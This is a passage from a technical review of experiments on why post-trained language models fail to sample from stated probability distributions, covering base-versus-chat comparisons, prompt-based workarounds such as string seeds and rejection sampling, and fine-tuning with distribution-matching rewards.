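Lovering and colleagues compared eight open base models with their chat versions and found that the chat versions' probabilities were much more concentrated. This comparison is weak on the marble problems and the stories because the base models gave the valid options a combined probability of only 30% to 63%, with the rest going to other continuations of the sentence. A third set of problems asked for a number from a short interval, and the base models gave the valid numbers a combined probability of 82% to 96%. The correct distributions there had an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 2.27 bits, and the chat versions' entropy was 1.19 bits lower than the base models'. The chat versions' prompts also told them to match the numbers in the text, which gave them an advantage.

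Gu, De and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked models for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances. The post-trained Qwen3-8B gave its two most likely digits 66% and 31%, while its base model gave each digit between about 5% and 14%. Calculated from the published probabilities, the total variation distance (TV) from uniform is 0.12 for the base model and 0.77 for the post-trained one. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rises from 0.11 to 0.65 after post-training.

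A target that gives every option equal probability can't show whether a base model follows instructions, because a model that ignored the prompt and spread its probability evenly would get a perfect score. Jang and colleagues used more varied targets and three model families, with 200 independent calls per target. The table gives the TV of the base model, followed by that of the post-trained model. The last column gives the error of an even guess for comparison.

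| Target | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.11 / 0.45 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.80 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average, including a fair coin | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.18 |

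In all three families, the post-trained model has a higher average error than the base model, and a second run gave the same ranking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors exactly match those of a model that always gives one of the most likely answers. Llama is an exception on the 70/30 target, where the post-trained model did as well as a perfect sampler would, but the base model did not.

The base models' averages match the score of an even guess, which is 0.18, or about 0.20 after allowing for chance in 200 draws. None of the three base models beat an even guess on the 50/20/10/10/10 target. All three were clearly closer than an even guess only on the 70/30 target, where Mistral's base model was about as close as a perfect sampler. These results are good evidence that post-training reduces variation, but much weaker evidence that base models can follow a stated distribution and later lose the ability.

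The prompts also differed. Base models often fail to follow an instruction without examples, so Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples first. The post-trained models received only the instruction, in their usual chat format. Three further tests help separate the effect of post-training from other differences.

The first used OLMo 2 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The average TV on the same five targets rose at every stage.

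| Stage | What the stage trains on | Average TV |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Answers that software can check | 0.442 |

Each training stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so the increases don't measure what each kind of training would do alone. Reinforcement learning added the least, but it started with a model whose answers had already lost much of their variety.

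A second test checked whether further training of any kind would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without being turned into an assistant. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the post-trained assistant's was 0.540. More training alone is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

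The third test changed the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of the post-trained model, then added various multiples of the difference back to the base model. A multiple of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the post-trained model, and 1.25 moves the weights 25% further in the same direction. Every version received the same prompt, with the three examples.

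| Multiple of the difference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, after example answers only: TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5: TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of the top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

When both models received the same prompt, the error still rose by 0.261 between Qwen's base and post-trained weights, compared with 0.337 when each had its own kind of prompt. The prompt format can therefore account for only about a quarter of the original difference. This comparison is the closest of these to a controlled experiment, and it shows that the change in weights produces the loss of variety in these two models. It can't show which training examples or objective changed the weights in that way.

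Base models can also write lists that follow a given distribution. Given one worked example, the Llama-3.1-8B base model wrote 20-entry lists with an average TV of 0.08 on the five targets, compared with 0.06 for the post-trained version. On the two uneven five-way targets, the base model's lists had TVs of 0.17 and 0.11, while its separate draws had TVs of 0.33 and 0.30. So a gap already existed in this base model, and post-training widened it mainly by making the separate draws worse. The evidence covers one model and relies on lists, which a model can write without being able to make a fresh draw.

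### Rewards as an explanation

Jang and colleagues' explanation is that rewards for single answers select for collapse. In the weather example, varying the forecast at 70/30 lowered accuracy from 70% to 58%. More generally, if a model predicts "rain" with probability *p* on such mornings and earns a point for each correct answer, its expected score is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

The score is linear in *p*, so the best policy always sets *p* to 0 or 1. Even if it rained only 51% of the time, the model would score highest by predicting rain every time.

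Training on ordinary text works differently. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "A" follows a certain opening 70% of the time and "B" follows it 30% of the time, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. A network that always predicted "A" with certainty would incur an infinite penalty whenever "B" appeared. The two kinds of training therefore pull the same probability toward different values.

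Developers often limit how far rewards can move a model by adding a penalty for departing from its earlier probabilities. Under the policy that best balances reward against this penalty, the log-odds between two answers change by the difference in their rewards divided by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.02, which Arabi and colleagues used in their training runs, a reward difference of only 0.1 changes the log-odds by 5. That would reduce the lower-reward answer's share from 30% to 0.3%. A slight but consistent preference for one answer could therefore remove nearly all the variation.

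This mechanism fits the general direction of the results, but Jang and colleagues did not test it, and several findings don't follow from it. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning on example answers without a reward stage, yet its error more than doubled. The first stage of OLMo 2's post-training also uses only example answers and accounts for about two fifths of the model's total increase in error. Llama, whose post-training used human preferences, had the smallest increase of the three families. A reward for the likelier answer would have pushed Qwen's coin-flip probabilities toward tails, but the model favored heads.

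Training on example answers might also reduce variation, because a data set with one answer to each question provides little information about how answers to the same question should vary. Arabi and colleagues mention another proposed cause, that people who rate answers tend to prefer typical text. The comparisons don't separate these possible causes. They also don't establish that post-training included any requests for random draws, so the habit of giving one best answer may have carried over from other tasks.

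To separate the causes, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on the same questions with different objectives, then measure each copy's probabilities on the same targets. Jang and colleagues' comparisons stop at models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where matching base and post-trained versions are easy to obtain. OpenAI has not released a base model for GPT-4o, so outside researchers can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 14.75 came from post-training.

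## Experiments that change the prompt or the procedure

A model that answers with a single token has to read the target distribution, work out the probability of each option and give the tokens those probabilities, all in one step. Researchers have tried rewording the request. They have also split up the work by having a program do part of it or having the model write part of it out. If the answers then match the target, the model must be doing the remaining parts correctly.

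### Telling the model what is wrong

Jang and colleagues first tried to correct GPT-4o by changing only the prompt. The table gives the TV over 200 independent calls for three of their five targets and the average for all five.

| Prompt | Fair coin | 70/30 | 1 to 5, equally likely | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.743 | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's past answers | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.655 | 0.47 |
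| Apologizes for unclear instructions | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.685 | 0.48 |
| Describes the error as "the assistant's" | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and asks for a correction | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.580 | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws | 0.485 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.50 |
| Asks for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.43 |
| Gives a sampling algorithm | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.48 |

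On the 70/30 target, six of the seven corrections left the error at 0.300, the same as for a model that always answers "A". Even showing the model 20 shuffled examples in the right proportions did not reduce the error.

Feedback is limited here because every call receives the same text. The prompt can specify that "B" should occur more often, but not whether this particular call should produce a "B". Feedback can therefore help only if the model changes the probability of "B", but GPT-4o tended to keep giving mostly the same answer or switch to giving mostly another. Naming the bias in the prompt raised the error on the 40/10/0/10/40 target from 0.600 to 0.780. An error that large means GPT-4o overcorrected and mostly gave the unlikely options, with "1" and "5" together making up at most 22% of its answers instead of 80%.

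Step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-4o's fair coin flips close to 50/50 but didn't help with the 70/30 target, so it didn't give the model control over its probabilities. The prompt told the model to reason silently and write only the result, so it couldn't write anything random before answering. Xiao and colleagues instead asked models to write up to 500 words of reasoning before each coin flip. Llama-3.1-70B improved slightly with longer reasoning, but GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-72B showed no consistent improvement and sometimes did worse. More text helps only if the model uses it to produce something random and then bases its answer on the result.

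### A random number that the model picks

The last row of the table uses a standard algorithm. The model lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and outputs the option that *u* falls on. For the 70/30 target, it outputs "A" whenever *u* is below 0.7, which is the same rule a decoder can apply.

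Jang and colleagues extracted *u* from each of 1,000 GPT-4o responses and checked whether the answer followed from it. A uniform *u* would have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

| Target | Average *u* | Standard deviation | Range | Answers that follow from *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.451 | 0.185 | 0.12–0.74 | 99.5% |
| 70/30 | 0.460 | 0.059 | 0.23–0.65 | 100% |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.349 | 0.144 | 0.12–0.82 | 97.5% |
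| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.465 | 0.166 | 0.12–0.87 | 37.5% |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.370 | 0.107 | 0.12–0.65 | 20.0% |

With the algorithm, GPT-4o had to choose a number instead of a letter, and it did not sample the number properly either. On the 70/30 target, it applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but it never picked a number above 0.65, so it always answered "A".

The last two rows show a separate failure, in which GPT-4o wrote down a value of *u* and then mostly gave an answer that didn't follow from it. The number of options can't fully explain this, since the model followed the rule on another target with five options. Following *u* wouldn't have reproduced the 50/20/10/10/10 target either, because values up to 0.65 select only the first two options.

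Jang and colleagues conclude that prompts of this kind can't fix sampling, because the random number the algorithm uses is biased. Two other groups tested that explanation by changing where the random number comes from.

### Random numbers from outside the model

Gu, De and colleagues removed the model's biased choice of *u* by putting the random number in the prompt, as with the 0.639 that Qwen3-32B turned into "purple". The model then only had to convert the number into a sample. Only Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could do this for both digits and the bell curve. The 4-billion version passed the tests only for digits, and the 1.7-billion version passed for neither. Larger models could also convert random numbers into samples from more complicated distributions, including four directions with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%.

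They then gave the models the code of a pseudo-random number generator and a seed, the number that sets the generator's starting point, and had them work out its output without running the code. Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. The models struggled with a generator for the bell curve, which required multiplying very large numbers. When the models had to pick the seed themselves, they favored certain seeds and the bias returned, the same failure that GPT-4o showed with *u*.

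A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but it may still lack a random seed. The Gemini models wrote suitable Python code but usually didn't set a seed. The system that ran the code behaved deterministically, probably because each call started it from the same state. Gu, De and colleagues therefore told the models to seed the generator, for example with the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this and sampled correctly, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes didn't set the seed. Time-based seeds can also produce biased results when many calls run at almost the same moment. The researchers suggest giving the model a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

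### Random numbers from a long string

A model can also supply its own randomness if it can spread that randomness across a string instead of putting it all in one short number. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then compute the answer from it. For a 70/30 split between "A" and "B", a model could write "k7Qz", add up the characters' standard numeric codes (107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365), and answer "A" if the last digit of the sum is below 7. Here that digit is 5, so the answer is "A".

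They measured error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TV, is zero when two distributions are identical. The table shows the average error over ten runs of 100 calls each, in thousandths, first for an ordinary prompt and then with the string. In the coin task, heads has a probability of 30%. In the other task, one of nine words has a probability of 36% and the rest have 8% each.

| Model | 30/70 coin | Nine words |
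|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 / 9.6 | 290.3 / 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 / 3.5 | 297.3 / 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 / 13.1 | 61.6 / 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 / 2.5 | 260.6 / 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 / 1.5 | 138.2 / 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 13.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 117.3 in all ten runs, the score for always answering "tails". With the string, its score corresponds to a typical TV of about 0.13, about 0.05 of which would be due to chance. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did about as well as the random number generator.

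The string works because adding up many characters cancels out the bias in each. Suppose that a character's code is odd 70% of the time, and that the model answers "heads" when the sum of the codes is odd. With one character, the model answers "heads" 70% of the time. With two characters it does so 42% of the time, and with ten, 49.995%. More generally, Misaki and Akiba prove that for *M* equally likely options, where *M* is a prime number, the distance from the target apart from chance error is at most

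½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂) ⋯ (2dₙ),

where *dᵢ* is the TV between a uniform distribution and the remainder after dividing the code of character *i* by *M*. Every character with *d* below ½ makes the bound smaller. This version assumes that the characters are independent of one another, but the paper also proves a result for dependent characters, using a more elaborate calculation than a sum.

If a model writes the same string in every call, the string adds no randomness, and *d* can reach ½ or more. The method can also fail when a model takes a shortcut. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the string's first character, so any bias in that character carried over to the answer. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often couldn't do the calculation.

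These results conflict with Jang and colleagues' conclusion that an algorithm in the prompt can't fix sampling, although both groups tested GPT-4o. The results probably differ because *u* is a short number whose value depends on one or two digits, while a string spreads the randomness over many tokens, none of which needs exactly the right probability. The decoder already provides enough randomness for a faithful answer by drawing each token in the string.

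Misaki and Akiba also gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string in the prompt of each call. This improved its sampling too, but strings the model wrote itself worked better for uneven target distributions. The researchers suggest that a model writes strings of a length and type that it can use easily.

### A program proposes and the model decides

Xiao and colleagues adapted an older algorithm called rejection sampling, in which a program proposes answers and the model decides which to keep. Suppose that the target is a coin that gives "1" with a probability of 0.7. The program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result, along with descriptions of both coins. For each proposed result *x*, the model should accept with probability

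A(x) = P(x) / (M Q(x)),

where P is the target, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). In this case M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore always accept a "1", since 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and accept a "0" with a probability of 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43. Out of 100 proposals, it would keep on average all 50 ones and 21.4 of the 50 zeros, so 70% of the accepted results would be ones.

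Xiao and colleagues ran this procedure until each model had accepted 100 results for each of 101 coins. Llama-3.1-70B's average TV over the coins and four wordings of the target fell from 0.196 to 0.060. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03. Errors also fell for GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and most results across the four models improved by more than half.

This helps even though accepting a zero 43% of the time is itself a biased coin flip, because the model has to make a random decision only when the program proposes a zero. Ones are accepted automatically, which reduces the effect of any mistake. If the model accepts zeros 53% of the time instead of 43%, the share of ones becomes 1/(1 + 0.53), or about 65%, instead of 70%. An error of 10 percentage points in the decision therefore becomes an error of about 5 points in the result.

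Xiao and colleagues compare the largest possible errors of the two methods when the model's probabilities are off by at most *c* in either case. Rejection sampling has the lower limit if

c < 1/(Q(x̂) M) − 1,

where x̂ is the result that the model sometimes has to reject. For the 70% coin, *c* must be below 0.43. The condition becomes stricter as the target moves away from the fair coin.

The method can produce 70% ones only if the model already varies in whether it accepts or rejects zeros. If the model always rejects zeros, every accepted result is a one, and if it always accepts them, the results split evenly.

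The prompt's wording may also have contributed, so Xiao and colleagues tested it without the program's coin flips. They always proposed a "1" and adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance probability equaled the coin's bias. Llama's error was 0.117, so the wording alone produced more than half of the total improvement. The model's reasoning doesn't explain why, since it often left M out of the calculation. When the prompt instructed it to include M, the error was 0.183 with the wording alone, hardly better than ordinary sampling, and 0.073 with the full procedure. Xiao and colleagues credit the algorithm with most of the improvement, which fits the results from the corrected prompt, but with the original prompt the wording mattered at least as much.

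### Whether a one-call list is sampling or describing

One-call lists have a low error for a different reason, as varying their length shows. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 1 to 20 entries and pooled 40 lists of each length. The table gives the TV of the pooled entries.

| Target | 1 entry | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
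| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Asking for a list with one entry is the same as asking for an ordinary draw, and the model fails just as badly. With more entries, the errors on the last target, 50/20/10/10/10, are what a model would produce by counting. A fixed list of five entries can get no closer to that target than a TV of 0.20, which was exactly GPT-4o's error. A list of ten entries can match the target perfectly, and at that length GPT-4o's error fell to 0.01.

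Counting is only part of the explanation. If GPT-4o had written the same two numbers every time for the target of 1 to 5, the TV would have been at least 0.60. It was 0.24, so the pairs must have differed between calls, even though GPT-4o's 20-entry lists had nearly the same order every time.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang compared much longer lists, of 1,000 values, with 1,000 independent calls. For a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, the median error of the 11 models was 0.31 with independent calls and 0.06 with lists. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, with an error of 0.02 with independent calls and 0.13 with lists. GPT-4o's lists did best on the statistical test, passing on six of the 15 distributions, but the median model passed on only one. Lists also weren't consistently better than independent calls. Mistral Small's lists were further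 from the target on seven distributions.

The paper's explanation is that each new entry can correct for earlier ones, but errors also build up as a list grows. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, lists became more accurate with length up to about 1,000 values, then less accurate. The paper reports a similar decline for independent calls, which can't have the same cause because no call includes information about how many others there are. Chance or a change in the service could explain it.

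Gu, De and colleagues separated the effect of earlier answers from that of the list format by requesting one draw per call and including all previous draws in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then produced digits in roughly equal proportions, although it tended to avoid digits it had just used. When the prompt included only the last draw, the strong bias remained. When they tested lists of 1,024 values, some lists repeated the same pattern every ten values, and the first value was biased across many lists.

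The first value in a list is the only one the model produces without seeing earlier entries, so it helps test what lists measure. First values don't follow the target distribution, as they should if lists showed an ability to sample. This supports Jang and colleagues' view that a list is a kind of description. In Meister and colleagues' survey tests, however, lists were less reliable descriptions than stated percentages.

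Meister and colleagues' use of lists as simulated respondents is still reasonable for estimating overall proportions, but it would mislead a researcher who also wants to know how much results vary between samples. The number of heads in 20 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of about 2.2, whereas GPT-4o's lists are nearly identical and would make the results look far too consistent.

### Drawing from the probabilities a model states

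A program can get a proper draw from a list by picking one entry at random. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to get more varied responses to open-ended requests. Its prompt asks the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model writes five jokes about coffee and gives each a probability, and one joke is then drawn according to those probabilities.

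If a program makes that draw, the model has only described a distribution. Verbalized Sampling is then much the same as asking for a distribution directly, as Jang and colleagues confirmed on their 100 Pew questions. GPT-4o's total variation distance from the human answers was 0.23 with Verbalized Sampling and 0.22 with their own request for a stated distribution, a difference that chance could explain.

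For open-ended requests, the stated probabilities may contribute little to the variety of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all possible answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. The test doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are right, and for a request such as a coffee joke, there is usually no target distribution to check them against.

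### Changing the prompt between calls

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona, which a stated distribution can't provide. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt. In each call, a program randomly picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three ways of phrasing the question and one of three positions for the persona's description. This reduced the TV of GPT-4o's pooled persona answers on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls.

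In a smaller test on 13 of the questions, changes to the order of the options and the phrasing together produced nearly all of the improvement. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words produced 13% of it. The method also worked for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For example, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's error from 0.525 to 0.345.

The randomness in this procedure comes from the program's choice of prompt. The answers can vary overall even if GPT-4o gives nearly the same answer every time it sees a given version, as long as different versions lead to different answers. The share of prompts that lead to "agree" may not equal the share of people who agree. When a model's answers hardly vary, adding almost any variation will reduce the average error.

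Jang and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the added variation reflected information the model had learned. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas pointed in the same direction as in the Pew data on 76% of questions, up from 64%. For Qwen3 8B, the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own stated distribution fell from 0.507 to 0.291, while the distance from an even split was 0.360. So the variation is more than noise, but the evidence for a close match is weak. On eight questions with two options, varying the prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's error from 0.150 to 0.222.

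Misaki and Akiba tested a similar method on DeepSeek-R1, with 50 paraphrases and a random order of options. It worked well when all options were equally likely but less well when they weren't. Shuffling can cancel a preference for a position or a phrase, which is enough when the target probabilities are equal, but it doesn't give the model the right odds when they are unequal.

### Which part of the task fails

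The methods differ most in where the randomness comes from and what they leave to the model.

| Method | Source of randomness | What the model has to do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks *u* | Decoder, in one short number | Pick *u* and look up the answer | GPT-4o's *u* is biased, and it follows *u* on three of five targets |
| Random number in the prompt | Program | Convert the number | Conversion works in Qwen3 from 8 billion parameters |
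| Long string | Decoder, over many tokens | Write a string and calculate | The decoder provides enough randomness |
| Rejection sampling | Program and decoder | Accept or reject | Imperfect random decisions can still be useful |
| Lists and stated probabilities | Program, if it picks the entry | Write the proportions | Knowledge of simple targets is intact |
| Varied prompts | Program | Answer each version | Some knowledge of less likely answers survives |

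Together, these results suggest that models fail to give each answer the right probability. They can often state the target distribution, and large enough models can calculate an answer from a random input. The decoder also provides enough randomness when a model generates a long string. This explanation is consistent with GPT-4o's token probabilities, which were wrong before the decoder sampled anything.

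No single model has gone through all of these tests. GPT-4o comes closest, but it didn't follow its own *u* on two targets, so we can't assume that even a capable model will do the calculation correctly. The most accurate methods also avoid the failing step instead of repairing it. For example, a model that adds up character codes can sample at 70/30 without giving the token "A" a probability of 0.7 when it answers.

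## Experiments that train models to sample what they state

Further training can correct a model's output probabilities directly instead of working around them. If brief training makes a model sample faithfully, the gap comes from how developers trained it, not from the design of language models. Several experiments support this for simple target distributions, but they are weaker evidence on whether a trained model samples using the same knowledge it uses to state a distribution.

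### Training on the target probabilities

The most direct approach is to penalize a model for every departure from the target distribution. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, did this with three post-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their penalty was

−Σ q(x) ln π(x),

where q(x) is the target probability of outcome *x* and π(x) is the model's probability. This extends the usual penalty for predicting text to all the valid answers at once, and it is smallest when π equals q. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. The additions came to less than 0.1% of each model's parameters.

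Before training, Gemma and Llama answered "5" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and none of the three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 calls. After training, all three produced the ten numbers about equally often. A version of Llama trained on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 also produced numbers about equally often for new ranges, such as 1 to 45, and for new wordings of the prompt.

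The models also learned to vary their answers when the researchers couldn't list every valid one. Before training, the models produced 129 to 225 different first names in 1,000 calls. After training on 200 names from American birth records, they produced 442 to 490, and most of their answers were not among the 200. Training on five kinds of request, such as fruits, occupations and dates, also made answers to a sixth kind more varied.

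These results show that training can reverse the collapse onto one answer, but not that a model can follow stated figures, because the targets were either uniform or absent from the prompt. A model could do well on these targets by spreading its probability across answers whenever the prompt contains "random", but that would fail on a 70/30 target.

### A reward that depends on the other answers

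Arabi and colleagues used prompts that specify the target and trained the model on its own answers. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer a reward. It then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Researchers first used GRPO in mathematics, where software can mark each answer right or wrong.

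No single coin flip is right or wrong, so the obvious reward is a score for the whole group of flips. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time and the model's ten flips contain nine heads and one tail. The total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0.20, so each flip receives a reward of −0.20. The group's average reward is also −0.20, and subtracting it from each flip's reward leaves zero. The same happens whatever the group's score. When Arabi and colleagues tried this for ten training steps, the model received no learning signal at any step.

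Their solution gives each answer its own reward,

r = 2(q − p),

where *q* is the target probability of that answer's outcome and *p* is how often the outcome occurs among the other answers in the group. In the example, each head has eight heads among the other nine flips, while the tail has no other tails.

| Outcome | q | p | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (nine flips) | 0.70 | 0.89 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
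| Tails (one flip) | 0.30 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.88 |

The average reward is −0.28, so each head ends slightly below zero and the tail well above it. Training then makes tails more likely.

An outcome earns less reward as it becomes more common, and its average reward reaches zero when the model's probability π(x) equals the target q(x). This reward therefore doesn't favor always giving the likelier answer, as a reward for accuracy would. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the average is subtracted, the expected training step moves the model in the direction that most reduces Σ (π(x) − q(x))², which is zero only at the target.

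Subtracting the average introduces a small bias toward common outcomes. By the paper's formula, training on the 70% coin would ideally end at 72.5% heads with groups of ten and 70.3% with groups of 64, the size used in the experiment. Including each answer in the calculation of its own *p* would roughly double the bias.

A simpler reward that scores the whole group of samples can produce a learning signal if the algorithm compares several groups for the same prompt, but it then favors the wrong model. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 rare outcomes share the remaining 10%. A model that always gives the common outcome has a TV of 0.100 in every group, so it scores better than a perfect sampler, whose groups of 64 draws have an average TV of 0.106 because of chance. Training with this reward left the median TV at 0.55 on most of the targets, the same as before.

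Rewarding only the sign of *q* − *p* worked about as well as the full formula, except on targets with many rare outcomes. If an outcome should occur 0.1% of the time, it is either absent from the other 63 answers or makes up at least 1.6% of them. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appeared, and training raises its probability to about 1.1%, roughly ten times the target. On Zipf distributions, in which each outcome is rarer than the one before, the median TV ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full formula.

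Arabi and colleagues also tried rewarding valid and varied answers without reference to the target distribution. This raised the median excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663, so encouraging randomness alone made sampling worse.

### Results on new targets

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about an hour on one graphics processor, using 80 targets from five families of distributions, including biased coins and Zipf distributions. For comparison, they trained another copy with the supervised penalty of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the median excess TV, followed by scores on two tests of general ability. The medians in the first two rows exclude the Zipf targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

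| Measure | Before training | Supervised training | Reward 2(q − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess TV, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess TV, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess TV, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Both methods greatly improved sampling on the families used in training. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training with the reward lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the target. The exactly calculated median TV on 27 of the training targets also fell, from 0.37 to 0.09.

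Supervised training matched the training targets more closely but lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. These losses may come more from how Arabi and colleagues ran the training than from the training penalty itself. They used five times the learning rate of their reward method, included no penalty for departing from the original model, and did not adjust the settings to protect other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained only small added matrices for at most 50 steps and reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

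The improvement varied across the new families. Median excess TV fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for logarithmic series, whose probabilities decline steadily like those of some training families. It fell from 0.662 to 0.436 for the highest of several dice, and did not fall for the number of empty boxes after balls land in them at random. The prompts for these new families listed the valid outcomes, unlike the original training prompts. When the researchers removed the list, about three quarters of the improvement remained, so the model was not just copying outcomes from it.

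In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on the urn prompts and on opinion questions from different countries, again with stated probabilities. They tested it on new prompts of both kinds and on the book preferences that Meister and colleagues collected, which were not part of the training. The table gives the median excess TV, with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model for comparison.

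| Test | Before training | After training | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in an urn | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Opinion questions | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Urns and opinions without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the model had to infer the distribution from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country. The improvement is notable because there were no percentages to copy. However, the figure combines two different tasks, since a model can count the balls in an urn but has to recall or guess a country's opinions. Training with the reward method also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points in this run.

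Training also helped when the model had to work out the possible answers itself. In one task, the prompt named a parent and eight children and asked for a random pair of siblings, so there were 28 valid pairs. Training removed 35% to 39% of the excess TV in two runs. In the first run, the share of valid pairs that appeared at least once in 500 draws rose from 71% to 93%.

### Training on named distributions

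In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested supervised training on 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In each prompt, they named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one random number. They trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. The test families included mixtures with four separate peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range.

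They compared two kinds of training data. The first gave the model the correct probabilities for each next token. For example, suppose the answers "12", "15" and "20" should occur 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be "1" or "2" with equal probability. After a "1", the next digit should be "2" 40% of the time and "5" 60% of the time. The second kind gave the model one random draw at a time as an example answer, with 32 fresh draws for each prompt during training.

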